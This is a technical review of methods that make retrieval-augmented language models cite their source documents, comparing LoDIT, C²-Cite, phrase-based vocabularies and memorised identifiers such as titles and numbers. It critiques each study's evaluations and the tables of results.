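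The first scheme resembles the tags in programming code, which language models have seen in large amounts. The other two test whether repeating a label strengthens its link with the text. The all-words scheme makes the input much longer, since five passages of 100 words need about 500 labels, compared with ten in the before-and-after scheme.

More repetition did not consistently help. Without training, the model had the best citation scores when labels surrounded each sentence. After training, the before-and-after scheme was best on all three datasets, with TRUST scores 2.7 to 5.4 points higher than the others. Results below are for that scheme unless stated otherwise.

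### Training the logits

Albarede and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 20,312 examples from three sources. One was the training set that Song and colleagues built for Trust-Align, in which GPT-4 combined claims known to be correct and their citations into model answers. The others were Hagrid, which contains human judgements of answers written by a language model, and ExpertQA, which contains questions and judgements from experts in many fields. In about a quarter of the examples, the documents do not contain the answer, so the correct response is a refusal.

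Each example has at least five documents and a reference answer that cites some of them. Albarede and colleagues removed the bracketed citations from the answers, so the model never learned to write any, and used them as targets for the logits instead. The training loss, which measures the model's error, has two parts:

L = 0.75 × L(answer) + 0.25 × L(attribution)

The answer loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. The attribution loss is a squared error. For a label k with logit lₖ and target tₖ, it adds (lₖ − tₖ)² at every token of the answer. The targets are:

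| The label belongs to | Target logit |
|---|---|
| A document that the reference answer cites for this sentence | 4 |
| Another document in the prompt | 2 |
| A randomly chosen document, presumably one added to bring the total to five | 0 |
| No document in the prompt | −2 |

As written, the paper's formula adds up the errors only for the cited documents, so the model could reach a perfect attribution loss by giving every label a logit of 4. The other three targets make sense only if the sum covers all ten labels, so Albarede and colleagues probably summed over all ten.

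Ordinary training depends only on the gaps between logits, so it does not determine whether a label's logit should be 4 or 14. The attribution loss does, because its squared error depends on the logit's actual value. This need not conflict with the answer loss, because the model can keep the correct word's logit far above 4. In an example that Albarede and colleagues plot, the correct document's label rises after training but still does not reach the top 1,000 candidates for the next token.

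They also tried training the labels' probabilities instead of their logits, which lowered the TRUST score by 5.8 to 8.9 points. The reason may be that the probabilities are so small. Suppose the next word has a logit of 20 and takes nearly all the probability. A label with a logit of 4 then has a probability of about 0.00001%, and one with a logit of 2 has about 0.0000015%. A loss that weights each error by such a probability is almost unaffected by the difference, while the squared error on the logits is 4 when the model predicts 2 and the target is 4.

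The choice of targets also determines what the trained logit means. Take a document in the prompt, and let p be the probability that the reference answer cites it for the current sentence, given everything the model has read and written so far. The target is 4 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so the average penalty for a logit l is

p(4 − l)² + (1 − p)(2 − l)²

This is smallest at l = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. If training works perfectly, a label's logit is 3.8 when the document has a 90% chance of being among the reference citations, and 2.6 when it has a 30% chance. A logit of exactly 3, which LoDIT uses as its threshold, corresponds to a 50% chance.

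### From token scores to citations

LoDIT uses two thresholds to turn the scores into citations. A token counts in favour of a document if the logit of the document's label is above 3 at that token. The software cites the document for a sentence if the number of such tokens exceeds 0.75 times the sentence's length.

Take the sentence "A rib steak comes from the rib primal of a beef animal." Counting each word as one token and leaving out the full stop, it has 12 tokens. Since 0.75 × 12 is 9, a document needs more than 9 tokens in its favour. With invented counts for four documents, the rule gives these results, shown beside those for two lower proportions:

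| Label | Tokens above 3 | Cited at 0.75 | Cited at 0.50 | Cited at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AA | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CC | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| DD | 0 | No | No | No |

AA misses by a single token, because exactly 9 is not enough. If no document passes for any sentence, the software replaces the whole answer with a standard refusal. This safeguard can raise the scores by itself. An answer without citations would have a citation recall of 0, but a refusal does not count toward citation groundedness and is the right response if the question was unanswerable. Albarede and colleagues do not report results without the safeguard.

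### Results on the Trust-Align evaluation

The main comparison is with the same Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on the Trust-Align training set. That model writes numbered markers as part of its answer. Both systems received the same five documents per question. Each cell gives LoDIT's score first:

| Dataset | Answer correctness | Grounded refusal | Citation groundedness | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
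| ASQA | 61.52 / 53.64 | 68.35 / 65.33 | 82.69 / 84.52 | 70.86 / 67.83 |
| QAMPARI | 31.73 / 10.69 | 69.24 / 68.83 | 41.91 / 51.05 | 47.63 / 43.53 |
| ELI5 | 27.98 / 25.52 | 65.58 / 67.09 | 53.28 / 39.91 | 48.94 / 44.18 |

LoDIT has the higher TRUST score on every dataset, but its citations are better only on ELI5. On ASQA the gain comes from better answers and, to a lesser extent, better refusals. On QAMPARI the gain comes almost entirely from better answers. Answer correctness is 21 points higher there, while citation groundedness is 9 points lower.

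The citations on QAMPARI may be weak because the answers are lists. ALCE's citation scores treat each item as a separate statement, but Albarede and colleagues describe their rule as working sentence by sentence. If they applied it to a whole list, every item would get the same citations. A document that supported only one film in a list of five could fail to reach 75% of the tokens, leaving that film without support. A document that did pass would also be cited for films it doesn't mention.

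The large gain in answer correctness on QAMPARI is probably partly due to a weak baseline. Song and colleagues' own model, trained with Trust-Align on the slightly older Llama 3 8B, scored 33.85 for answer correctness on QAMPARI, compared with 10.69 for Albarede and colleagues' version. Its TRUST score of 50.99 on QAMPARI is also higher than LoDIT's, but its scores of 66.45 on ASQA and 44.83 on ELI5 are lower. Albarede and colleagues suspect that the difference on QAMPARI comes from the base model.

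The comparison also changes several things at once. LoDIT had training examples from Hagrid and ExpertQA that the baseline lacked, as well as different labels, an extra loss and the refusal safeguard. A fairer control would train the model to write its citations using the same 20,312 examples. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reading logits.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Albarede and colleagues report the TRUST scores of the two other marking schemes twice, and the figures differ by up to 2.9 points for what appears to be the same configuration, nearly as much as LoDIT's 3.0-point lead on ASQA. They found the leads over the baseline statistically significant on all three datasets, but a test that compares two trained models on the same questions does not measure how much the result would vary if the models were retrained.

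### Which parts of the method matter

Albarede and colleagues replaced parts of LoDIT one at a time and measured the TRUST score:

| Version | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.86 | 47.63 | 48.94 |
| Cites a document if one token scores highly | 67.76 | 47.27 | 46.65 |
| Cites a document if its average logit is high | 69.31 | 45.55 | 46.98 |
| Trains label probabilities instead of logits | 62.01 | 39.44 | 43.18 |
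| No training of label logits | 55.13 | 25.13 | 30.01 |
| Compares label scores with and without the documents | 50.36 | 26.53 | 29.99 |

Training the logits matters most, since the score falls by 16 to 22 points without it. The drop suggests that label logits that rank documents well when a prompt asks for a label are poor guides while the model is writing an answer. But the size of the drop is hard to interpret, because a logit of 3 has no particular meaning before training, and Albarede and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the threshold. The untrained logits may have ranked the documents reasonably well but needed a different threshold.

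The last version in the table tries to remove the model's built-in preference for a label by running the model twice, once with the documents and once without, and comparing the label's scores. It took nearly twice as long per question as LoDIT: 771 milliseconds versus 403 on ASQA, 441 versus 227 on QAMPARI, and 734 versus 376 on ELI5. Running the two passes in parallel would narrow the gap. Albarede and colleagues give no time for the model answering without any attribution, so we don't know exactly how much time reading the logits adds, but LoDIT adds little beyond a few label tokens in the prompt and some arithmetic.

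The low TRUST scores of the two-run version do not count against context removal in general, because this version still relies on the label's score, whereas other methods remove documents and measure the effect on the words of the answer. The formula in the paper also appears to be reversed, which may be a printing error. It subtracts the score with documents from the score without them, so a label whose score rose because of its document would get a negative contribution.

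LoDIT tolerated small changes to the prompt. With six documents instead of the five used in training, TRUST fell by 0.6% on ASQA, 5.3% on QAMPARI and 3.3% on ELI5. With four, it fell by 3.1%, 3.2% and 5.3%. Passage order mattered only early in training, when the model did slightly better with the most relevant passage last.

### The comparison with MIRAGE

LoDIT's other main rival is MIRAGE, which searches inside the model for evidence that it used a document. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed it to work without any training. It has two steps:

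1. For each token of the answer, MIRAGE computes the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents and measures how far they differ. It keeps tokens whose difference is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer.
2. For each of these tokens, it finds the word the model would have preferred without the documents. It then calculates how strongly each token in the documents affects the gap between the probabilities of the two words. The strongest few, such as the top 5%, determine which documents it cites.

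The first step needs two passes through the model. The second needs another, more compute-intensive pass for every token the first step keeps, so the computation grows with the length of the answer and the documents.

On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE matched human judgements about which documents supported the answer in 83.4% of cases. On ELI5, Qi and colleagues compared it with citations that the models wrote themselves. With MIRAGE, the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall was 45.6 for Zephyr, up from 30.6 with the model's own citations, and 27.6 for Llama 2, up from 26.0.

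Albarede and colleagues ran MIRAGE with Llama 3.1 8B and its default settings. Its citation groundedness was 52.92 on ASQA, 23.70 on QAMPARI and 39.47 on ELI5, well below LoDIT's 82.69, 41.91 and 53.28. However, the two methods cited sources for different text. MIRAGE's answer correctness is identical to the untrained model's on all three datasets, which suggests that it added citations to the untrained model's answers. LoDIT added citations to answers from a model trained on thousands of well-supported examples. Running MIRAGE on LoDIT's answers would have separated the quality of the citations from the quality of the text. In their own comparison, Qi and colleagues removed the model's citations and had MIRAGE cite sources for the same answers.

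Citation groundedness also favours LoDIT because it rewards citing documents that support the answer, while MIRAGE looks for documents that influenced the answer. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, MIRAGE should cite that passage, but the score will count the citation as an error. LoDIT's higher score therefore shows that it is better at finding supporting documents, but not that its citations are more faithful.

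### Do the logits show that the model used a document?

Albarede and colleagues write that a label's logit captures "an explicit causal influence" between the document and the model's output, but neither the training nor the evaluation supports this claim.

The training targets come from citations in reference answers, which show whether a document supports a sentence. People, GPT-4 and other systems produced those citations before this model was trained, so the citations cannot show which documents the model uses. During training, the model also reads the reference answer instead of writing its own. It therefore learns to predict which documents support a given text. The evaluation also measures support, using an entailment model.

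In the earlier case, a model answers "Berlin" from memory while its prompt contains a document that names Berlin as the capital. LoDIT's training pushes the logit of that document's label toward 4 because the reference answer would cite the document. The logit would be high whether or not the model needed the document, so it cannot distinguish a faithful citation from a post-rationalized one.

The logits of the label and the next word can respond to different information in the model's final list of numbers, because their output embeddings differ. For example, the list could hold "Berlin" from memory along with the fact that document AA mentions Berlin. The label AA would respond to the second piece of information even if the first alone had determined the word. This weakens one argument for the causal reading, which is that the label and the next word come from the same computation.

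Training may still make the model more likely to use its documents. To predict the right label at every token, the model has to keep track of what each document contains while it writes, and it can then use that information to choose the next word. This is plausible but needs an experiment. A researcher could put a false date in a passage, as Abbas and colleagues do, and check whether the label's logit drops when the model gives the true date from memory. Albarede and colleagues report no test of this kind.

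### Sentence scores rather than word scores

LoDIT reads a score at every token, which might seem to show where each word came from. The results for different proportion thresholds suggest otherwise:

| TRUST score on | With 25% of tokens required | With 50% | With 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 69.19 | 69.85 | 70.86 |
| QAMPARI | 46.01 | 46.78 | 47.63 |
| ELI5 | 48.14 | 49.16 | 48.94 |

Tripling the required share changes the TRUST score by less than two points, so documents like AA and CC in the earlier example, which pass for between a quarter and three quarters of the tokens, must be fairly rare or have little effect on the score. Albarede and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is confident, with each label scoring either high or low throughout a sentence.

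A simpler explanation is that every token in a sentence has the same training target. The label BB should therefore have a logit of 4 at the opening "A" of "A rib steak comes from the rib primal", before the sentence has stated any fact. The model learns to repeat one prediction about the whole sentence at each token.

The rule depends on training that raises each supporting document's label across the whole sentence. For example, document AA supports the first half of the sentence "The rib section runs from rib six to rib twelve, and a rib steak comes from the rib primal," and BB supports the second. If the logits showed the source of each word, each label would pass for only about half of the tokens, and LoDIT would cite neither document.

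The logits are therefore not a good basis for highlighting individual words by source. Reading them at every token may also be unnecessary. At the end of a sentence the model has the whole text to compare with the documents, so a single reading there might work about as well, although Albarede and colleagues did not try it. The closest version they tested cites a document after one high score, and it lost only 0.3 to 3.1 points.

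The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the value of 0.75 was chosen. One passage says it was tuned on validation data from Hagrid, and another says it was tuned on the Trust-Align test set. Tuning on the test set would make the results look slightly too good, but LoDIT would still score higher than the Trust-Align baseline, because it has the higher TRUST score at all three values.

### Replications and later work

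LoDIT appears to have no published replication. The paper describes its code as publicly available, but the footnote gives only the placeholder "available after notification".

A later method, *C²-Cite* (2026), instead trains a model to produce citation tokens within its answer and links each token to the content of the document it cites.

LoDIT has been tested only with ten ordinary letter pairs on one model with 8 billion parameters. Reserved tokens should work too, since the squared error would pull their very low initial logits toward the same targets. They would also avoid accidental high scores, such as the one "II" gets after "World War". But the model would first have to learn to recognise them in the prompt, and 20,312 examples may not be enough for a system that needs many more than ten labels.

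## Training experiments with identifiers that carry the document's meaning

LoDIT's letter pairs are arbitrary, and "BB" has nothing to do with rib steaks outside the prompt. A developer can instead choose an identifier that reflects the document's content, such as its title, or a token whose embedding the software computes from the text. The model can then find the source by comparing the identifier with the sentence it has just written, as well as by tracking which label stood beside which passage. The drawback is that similar documents get similar identifiers, and the model may be able to guess an identifier from the topic alone.

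Some identifiers refer to a document only within a single prompt, while persistent identifiers refer to it permanently, and the model learns them in training.

| | Assigned for one prompt | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Letter pair, numbered marker | Random number, one added token per document |
| Carries meaning | Token computed from the document, phrase with a source label | Title, keywords |

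Most of the evidence for meaningful identifiers concerns persistent ones. The main test of meaningful identifiers assigned for a single prompt is the C²-Cite method.

### How C²-Cite computes a token from a document

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C²-Cite*, argue that language models treat markers such as [2] as generic placeholders, with only a weak link to the documents they stand for. Their method strengthens this link in four steps:

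1. *One token per marker.* Each numbered marker becomes a single special token.
2. *An embedding from the document.* The software looks up the input embedding of every token in document 2, averages them and uses the result as the embedding of that document's marker. A newly added token normally gets its meaning from training, but here the software computes a new embedding for every question.
3. *A router.* At each step of the answer, a small classifier reads the model's final list of numbers and estimates whether an ordinary token or a citation should come next.
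4. *A similarity match.* For a citation, a trained matrix turns the final list into a new list, z. Each document's average then acts as its output embedding: combined with z, it gives the document a score, which softmax turns into a probability.

The chosen marker then becomes part of the text, and the model takes its embedding as input at the next step. The model can therefore use a rough summary of the cited document when generating the words after the citation.

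Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the rib steak passage has three tokens, with embeddings (0, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which average to (1, 2). After the model writes "A rib steak comes from the rib primal", the router triggers a citation, and z is (0.5, 1.5).

| Document | Average embedding | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: rib eye | (2, 1) | 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 26.5% |
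| 2: rib steak | (1, 2) | 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.5 | 72.1% |
| 3: tax law | (−1, 0) | 0.5 × (−1) + 1.5 × 0 = −0.5 | 1.3% |

The model cites document 2. If that is correct, the penalty for the match is −ln(0.721), or about 0.33.

An average ignores word order. "The drug raised blood pressure and lowered heart rate" and "The drug lowered blood pressure and raised heart rate" contradict each other but contain the same words, so their averages are identical and the match would give the two documents equal probability whatever z is. Real passages rarely contain exactly the same words, but passages retrieved for the same question share much of their vocabulary. An opaque label avoids this problem because its embedding doesn't depend on the text. Whoever writes a web page also controls its average, and could in principle choose words that match many statements. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

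The training loss has four terms:

L = L(text) + 0.2 × L(match) + 0.1 × L(router) + 0.1 × L(attention)

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Text | A low probability for the correct ordinary token |
| Match | A low probability for the correct document at a citation |
| Router | Confusing places for a citation with places for an ordinary token |
| Attention | Giving earlier citations more or less weight than a set target |

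The last term concerns attention, the mechanism through which each position takes in information from earlier ones. Yu and colleagues set a target of 0.3 for a word's total attention to earlier citations, with larger shares for nearer citations. If the shares are inversely proportional to distance, a word 5 tokens after one citation and 15 tokens after another would have targets of 0.225 and 0.075. This term encourages the model to use the document summaries that the citation tokens carry.

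LoDIT trains its label scores at every word, while C²-Cite trains the match between text and documents only where a citation belongs. Software could compute C²-Cite's match mid-sentence, but nothing in the training makes the result meaningful there.

### Results on ALCE

Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic questions and cited answers from an existing collection called SynSciQA, then tested it on the three ALCE datasets. Their strongest rival was Front, which trains a model on cited answers written by GPT and teaches it to prefer them to a weaker model's answers. Each cell gives citation F1 (the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision), followed by answer correctness:

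| Method | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 57.9 / 38.6 | 34.3 / 9.2 | 14.3 / 18.6 | 35.3 / 22.1 |
| Front | 72.0 / 42.8 | 51.2 / 9.8 | 27.6 / 9.5 | 50.3 / 20.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on SynSciQA | 47.1 / 41.2 | 25.8 / 9.0 | 25.6 / 16.0 | 32.8 / 22.1 |
| C²-Cite | 75.3 / 48.8 | 54.8 / 10.7 | 29.6 / 13.8 | 53.2 / 24.3 |

C²-Cite has the best citation scores on all three datasets. It beats Front by an average of 2.9 points for citations and 3.6 for correctness, which Yu and colleagues report as relative gains of 5.8% and 17.4%. But Front is a weak baseline for correctness because it does worse on average than plain prompting. C²-Cite scores 10.2 points higher than plain prompting for correctness on ASQA, but 4.8 points lower on QAMPARI, where the answers are lists.

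The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more informative because both models learned from the same collection, which comes in three levels of quality. With the best data, C²-Cite's average citation F1 is 20.4 points higher. The lead is similar with the middle level (46.6 against 25.6) and the lowest (44.8 against 19.7). The method therefore has a large effect at all three levels, but it beats Front only with the best data. Yu and colleagues give no error margins, so the small lead over Front is less certain than the large one over ordinary fine-tuning.

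### What the ablation shows about opaque tokens

To test the computed embeddings, Yu and colleagues replaced them with standard token embeddings and kept the other settings the same. They also trained a version without the attention term. The table compares the citation F1 of both versions with that of ordinary fine-tuning, which uses numbered markers:

| Dataset | Full method | Standard embeddings | No attention term | Numbered markers |
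|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 75.3 | 48.8 | 70.4 | 47.1 |
| ELI5 | 54.8 | 38.5 | 50.8 | 25.8 |
| QAMPARI | 29.6 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 25.6 |

With standard embeddings, the markers are opaque special tokens. On ASQA and QAMPARI they did little better than numbered markers, so turning a marker into a single token and adding a router brought almost no benefit there. On ELI5 they did 12.7 points better. The computed embeddings account for most of C²-Cite's advantage on ASQA and over half of it on ELI5. Removing them also lowered answer correctness from 48.8 to 40.9 on ASQA and from 13.8 to 8.5 on QAMPARI.

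This result does not show that opaque tokens make poor identifiers in general. Yu and colleagues do not state how they initialised the standard embeddings or whether they trained them. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and usually leaves the embeddings unchanged. If the new tokens kept their initial embeddings, the ablation compared computed embeddings with untrained ones. It is also unclear whether the similarity match still used the document averages. If it did, the model still chose documents by content, and the ablation tested only what the model read after each citation.

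The attention term may have further disadvantaged the opaque tokens, since it pushes the model to attend to citation tokens even when they contain nothing useful. LoDIT's results suggest that opaque labels can work well on ASQA when training targets their scores directly, although its citation scores cover only the questions that the model answered.

A better control would give each marker the average embedding of a different, randomly chosen document. These embeddings would have the same typical size and spread as the real ones but the wrong content. If the citations stayed good, the benefit would come from having well-formed, distinct embeddings, but if they got much worse, it would come from the documents' meaning. Yu and colleagues do not report this test.

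### Citation training can make answers worse

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of the model on the same SynSciQA answers, one with citations and one without. The version trained with citations gave answers that were less correct. Yu and colleagues suggest that the markers disrupt patterns the model learned in pretraining and draw its attention away from the content.

The main results fit this only partly. Ordinary fine-tuning with citations matched plain prompting in average correctness, at 22.1, but did better on ASQA and worse on QAMPARI. Every fine-tuned model tested, including C²-Cite, scored below plain prompting on QAMPARI. The form of the answers may also contribute. ALCE gives full recall on QAMPARI for five correct items, so a model that has learned to write cited sentences may lose points by listing fewer items. The direct comparison of training with and without citations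 is better evidence of harm, because both models learned from the same answers.

LoDIT avoids markers in the text by reading the label scores separately. C²-Cite keeps the markers but gives them content that the model can use when predicting the next words. Both approaches could limit the damage, but neither team compared its full method with an otherwise identical model that never learned to cite.

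### Phrases that carry a source label

In an earlier method, the model copies a phrase and its source label together. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary*, let a model write several words in one step by adding phrases to its vocabulary for each input. For question answering, the method works as follows:

1. Software extracts phrases from the retrieved documents and attaches the document's number to each, as in "rib primal[2]".
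2. A second, smaller model, the phrase encoder, turns each labelled phrase into a single embedding.
3. The software adds these embeddings to the main model's input and output tables.
4. The phrases compete with ordinary tokens at each step. When the model picks one, it writes the words and the citation together.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ASQA with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and three documents per question:

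| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Answer (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | 0.62 | 1.54 | 6.00 |
| With phrases made from any short run of words | 9.76 | 29.30 | 8.88 |
| With grammatically complete phrases | 2.94 | 9.17 | 9.87 |
| Same training, no phrases | 0.20 | 0.44 | 8.81 |

The phrases clearly improved the citations, though from a very low starting point. Most of the improvement in the answers came from the additional training on Wikipedia text, since the version without phrases improved nearly as much.

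Copying a phrase guarantees that the words occur in the cited document, but the document may not support the sentence. A phrase such as "comes from the" could appear in a passage about anything, which may help explain why precision stayed below 30. The phrase encoder also reads each phrase without the surrounding text, so if two documents contain the same phrase, their vocabulary entries differ only in their numbers, and the model must again choose between opaque labels.

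### Titles and numbers as persistent identifiers

Researchers have compared meaningful and opaque identifiers more often for documents that a model memorises. An early example is Galactica, a science model from Meta trained on a collection including 48 million papers. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) marked every citation in the training text with one special token at the start and another at the end. These tokens show where a citation is, and the text between them identifies the paper.

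The researchers compared two kinds of identifier, the paper's title with an author's name and an alphanumeric ID. For each kind, they trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters and asked it for the paper that introduced a given machine-learning method. The table groups the results by how often the training data cites the paper. A hallucinated identifier presumably matches no real paper, while an incorrect one belongs to the wrong paper.

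| Citations in the data | Titles: correct / hallucinated / incorrect | IDs: correct / hallucinated / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% / 54.5% / 31.7% | 1.8% / 3.5% / 94.7% |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0% / 15.8% / 41.2% | 38.8% / 3.0% / 58.2% |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6% / 8.3% / 27.1% | 63.5% / 1.0% / 35.4% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% / 0.0% / 21.4% | 78.6% / 0.0% / 21.4% |

Titles help most with papers that the model has rarely seen cited. With enough examples, it learns an opaque ID just as well. A reader who looks up a made-up title will find no such paper and notice the mistake, but a wrong ID usually belongs to a real, unrelated paper. Later systems allow only identifiers on a list, which prevents made-up ones but turns some of these errors into citations of the wrong paper.

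Taylor and colleagues chose paper titles as the identifiers for their final models. The largest, with 120 billion parameters, identified the right paper for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning concepts, compared with 30.9% for a keyword search.

#### One added token per document

A persistent identifier can also be a single token. Pradeep and colleagues gave each document its own vocabulary entry and compared these tokens with two kinds of digit strings. The first was the document's existing number in the collection. The second encoded meaning by grouping similar documents and using one digit for each level of grouping, so related documents shared their first digits.

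With about 110,000 Wikipedia documents, the three kinds of identifier performed about equally. The best model for each ranked the right document first for 70.7% of questions with single tokens, 69.7% with existing numbers and 69.5% with meaningful digits. The single tokens added 80 million parameters to a model of 220 million.

The added tokens for 8.8 million web passages took up about 7 billion parameters. The score below is 100 times the average of 1/rank for the right passage, counting 0 if it is not in the top ten.

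| Identifier | Parameters in total | Computation per query (trillion operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 7.0 billion | 0.9 | 24.2 |
| Existing number | 220 million | 1.4 | 13.3 |
| Existing number, larger model | 2.8 billion | 9.3 | 26.7 |

Single tokens did much better than digit strings when the underlying model was the same size. Pradeep and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that the single tokens add, since a larger model with digit strings did even better with fewer parameters in total. But the smaller model with single tokens needed only about a tenth of the larger model's computation, because it produces each identifier in one step. An ordinary search system that compares embeddings scored 34.8, higher than any of these models.

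The meaningful digits scored only 11.8 on this collection, slightly below the score for the existing numbers. Encoding a document's meaning therefore does not help by itself. The code also has to be easy for the model to learn, and words may have an advantage because the model was already trained on them.

#### Numbers and titles in PDMR

The most recent comparison supports the use of words. Oussaidene and Boughanem (2026), in *PDMR*, split each document into short passages and gave each passage its own identifier. They trained T5-base, the same size of model that Pradeep and colleagues started from, to produce the right identifier for a search query. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right document came first:

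| Identifier | Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | MS MARCO (web pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 45.62 | 22.73 |
| Passage title | 48.81 | 28.61 |
| Passage title, then document title | 49.34 | 28.92 |
| Document title, then passage title | 53.60 | 29.69 |

The order of the titles matters because the model writes an identifier from left to right. When the document's title comes first, the model selects a document before it selects a passage.

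These models had learned only from synthetic queries. When Oussaidene and Boughanem added real ones, the best titles' lead over random numbers on Natural Questions shrank from 8.0 points to 1.5 (66.74 against 65.25). As with Galactica, more examples largely made up for the identifier's lack of meaning. This did not happen on MS MARCO, where the lead was 8.0 points even with the better way of assigning real queries to passages. Web pages have more mixed content than Wikipedia articles, so a query that fits a page may have little to do with some of its passages, and the added examples are less reliable.

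### Learning to cite from memory

A model that cites from memory has a harder task than a search model, because it has to answer the question as well as name a document. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model to do both. They continued the pretraining of TinyLlama on 100,000 synthetic documents, each containing an identifier and facts about invented people. They then fine-tuned it on half of the documents to answer questions and cite a source, and tested it on the other half.

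When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could not cite the test documents reliably. It seemed to link the identifier with the document as a whole rather than with individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked, but increased the training text by about 80%. Placing it once at the end also worked if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

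Khalifa and colleagues also compared meaningful and opaque identifiers. The meaningful ones combined the first three letters of the last names in a document, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh", and the opaque ones were random eight-digit numbers.

| Identifier | Correct answers | Correct citations, among correct answers | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last names | 88.8% | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Random number | 95.9% | 39.8% | 38.2% |

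The last column multiplies the other two. The model cited better with names but answered more questions correctly with random numbers, so the overall difference was small. Both versions gave more correct answers than a model trained without identifiers, which reached 80.9%. This contrasts with Yu and colleagues' finding that citation training can make answers worse. Repeating an identifier after every fact may have helped the model memorise the facts, a benefit that would not matter when the documents are in the prompt.

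A model could take a shortcut by building an identifier from the last name in the question. Khalifa and colleagues checked for this by comparing the ten most likely identifiers for questions about two people with the same last name. The two lists had little in common, so the model was relying on more than the name.

#### Passive and active indexing

*CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moved from synthetic biographies to real documents and used their titles as identifiers. In *passive indexing*, the title follows each stretch of text, and the model has to learn the connection by itself. *Active indexing* adds synthetic exercises in two directions. In forward exercises, the model is given a document's title and answers questions about its contents. In backward exercises, it writes an answer that combines several documents and cites each by title.

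The table gives citation precision for Qwen-2.5-7B after each kind of training, and for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, with a few worked examples in its prompt:

| Questions | Documents | Passive | Active | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| ELI5 | Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| SciQAG | Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| RepliQA | Invented documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not tested |

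Active indexing helped in every case, and it helped most when the model could not already guess the titles. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is uneven because Huang and colleagues restricted the Qwen models to titles in the collection but could not do the same for GPT-4.1.

Active indexing also used much more text, adding 2.75 billion synthetic tokens to a collection of 390 million. To see whether quantity explained the result, Huang and colleagues trained other models on repeated or paraphrased documents. Repetition did not help, and paraphrases helped less than the exercises. They then tested how well models could pick the right RepliQA title from different kinds of information:

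| Information given to the model | Passive | Passive, with more repetition | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| The question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| The question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

With more repetition, the model could name most documents when it saw their full text, but it rarely named the source of an answer. Memorising an identifier is therefore a separate skill from using it, and using it needs its own training.

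Huang and colleagues chose titles after a preliminary test in which a small Llama model had to match scientific papers with their identifiers. The model ranked the right identifier first for 53.3% of papers when the identifiers were titles, 26.7% to 32.0% when they were keyword labels of several kinds, and 2.0% when they were digits that encoded groups of similar papers. As in Pradeep and colleagues' experiments, giving digits a meaning was not enough to make them work well as identifiers.

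Titles can also make a model look better at citing than it is. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a small Llama model with no training on document identifiers answered 34.7% of questions correctly but cited a correct Wikipedia title for 59.6%. Wikipedia titles are often the names of the things people ask about, so the model could name the right article without knowing the answer. Guessing explains less of the result on RepliQA. When Huang and colleagues sorted all 6,822 titles by similarity to the question and answer, the correct title ranked 208th on average. Citation precision was 40% even for the least obvious titles.

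On RepliQA, the model answered 31.9% of questions correctly from memory, compared with 62.2% when it received five well-chosen documents. When most of the search results were poor, accuracy with documents fell to 19.8%, so citing from memory may be most useful as a fallback. To cite from memory, the model also needs further training whenever the collection changes.

### From memorised identifiers to identifiers in the prompt

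Titles generally work better than numbers in these studies, but the result may not hold for identifiers given in the prompt. A model that cites from memory has to reconstruct the identifier from its weights. A title makes this easier because the model can often infer much of it from the paper's subject. When the identifier is in the prompt, the model can copy it, so it matters less how easy it is to remember. The model also chooses among a handful of documents instead of thousands or millions.

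The numbers in these studies were also strings of digits. The token "3" appears in the identifiers of many unrelated documents, and the model has to get every digit right. Giving each document its own single token avoids both problems. Pradeep and colleagues used the only persistent identifiers that were opaque single tokens, and these did at least as well as digit strings in the best models of the same base size. So some of the disadvantage of numbers may come from spelling them out rather than from their lack of meaning.

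Galactica's alphanumeric IDs performed as well as titles once the model had seen a paper cited hundreds of times. A label that stands for a new document in every prompt cannot gain meaning through repetition in this way. C²-Cite avoids this problem by computing a new embedding each time, so its results are more relevant to identifier tokens in the prompt than any comparison of titles and numbers.

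The difference between passive and active indexing is more likely to carry over to reserved tokens. A model that has only seen these tokens beside documents may not learn to cite with them. LoDIT and C²-Cite both include training that requires the model to connect the identifier with a statement.

The memory studies also show an advantage of opaque labels. A model that can guess a Wikipedia title from the question still cannot guess which of five passages a system has randomly labelled BB.

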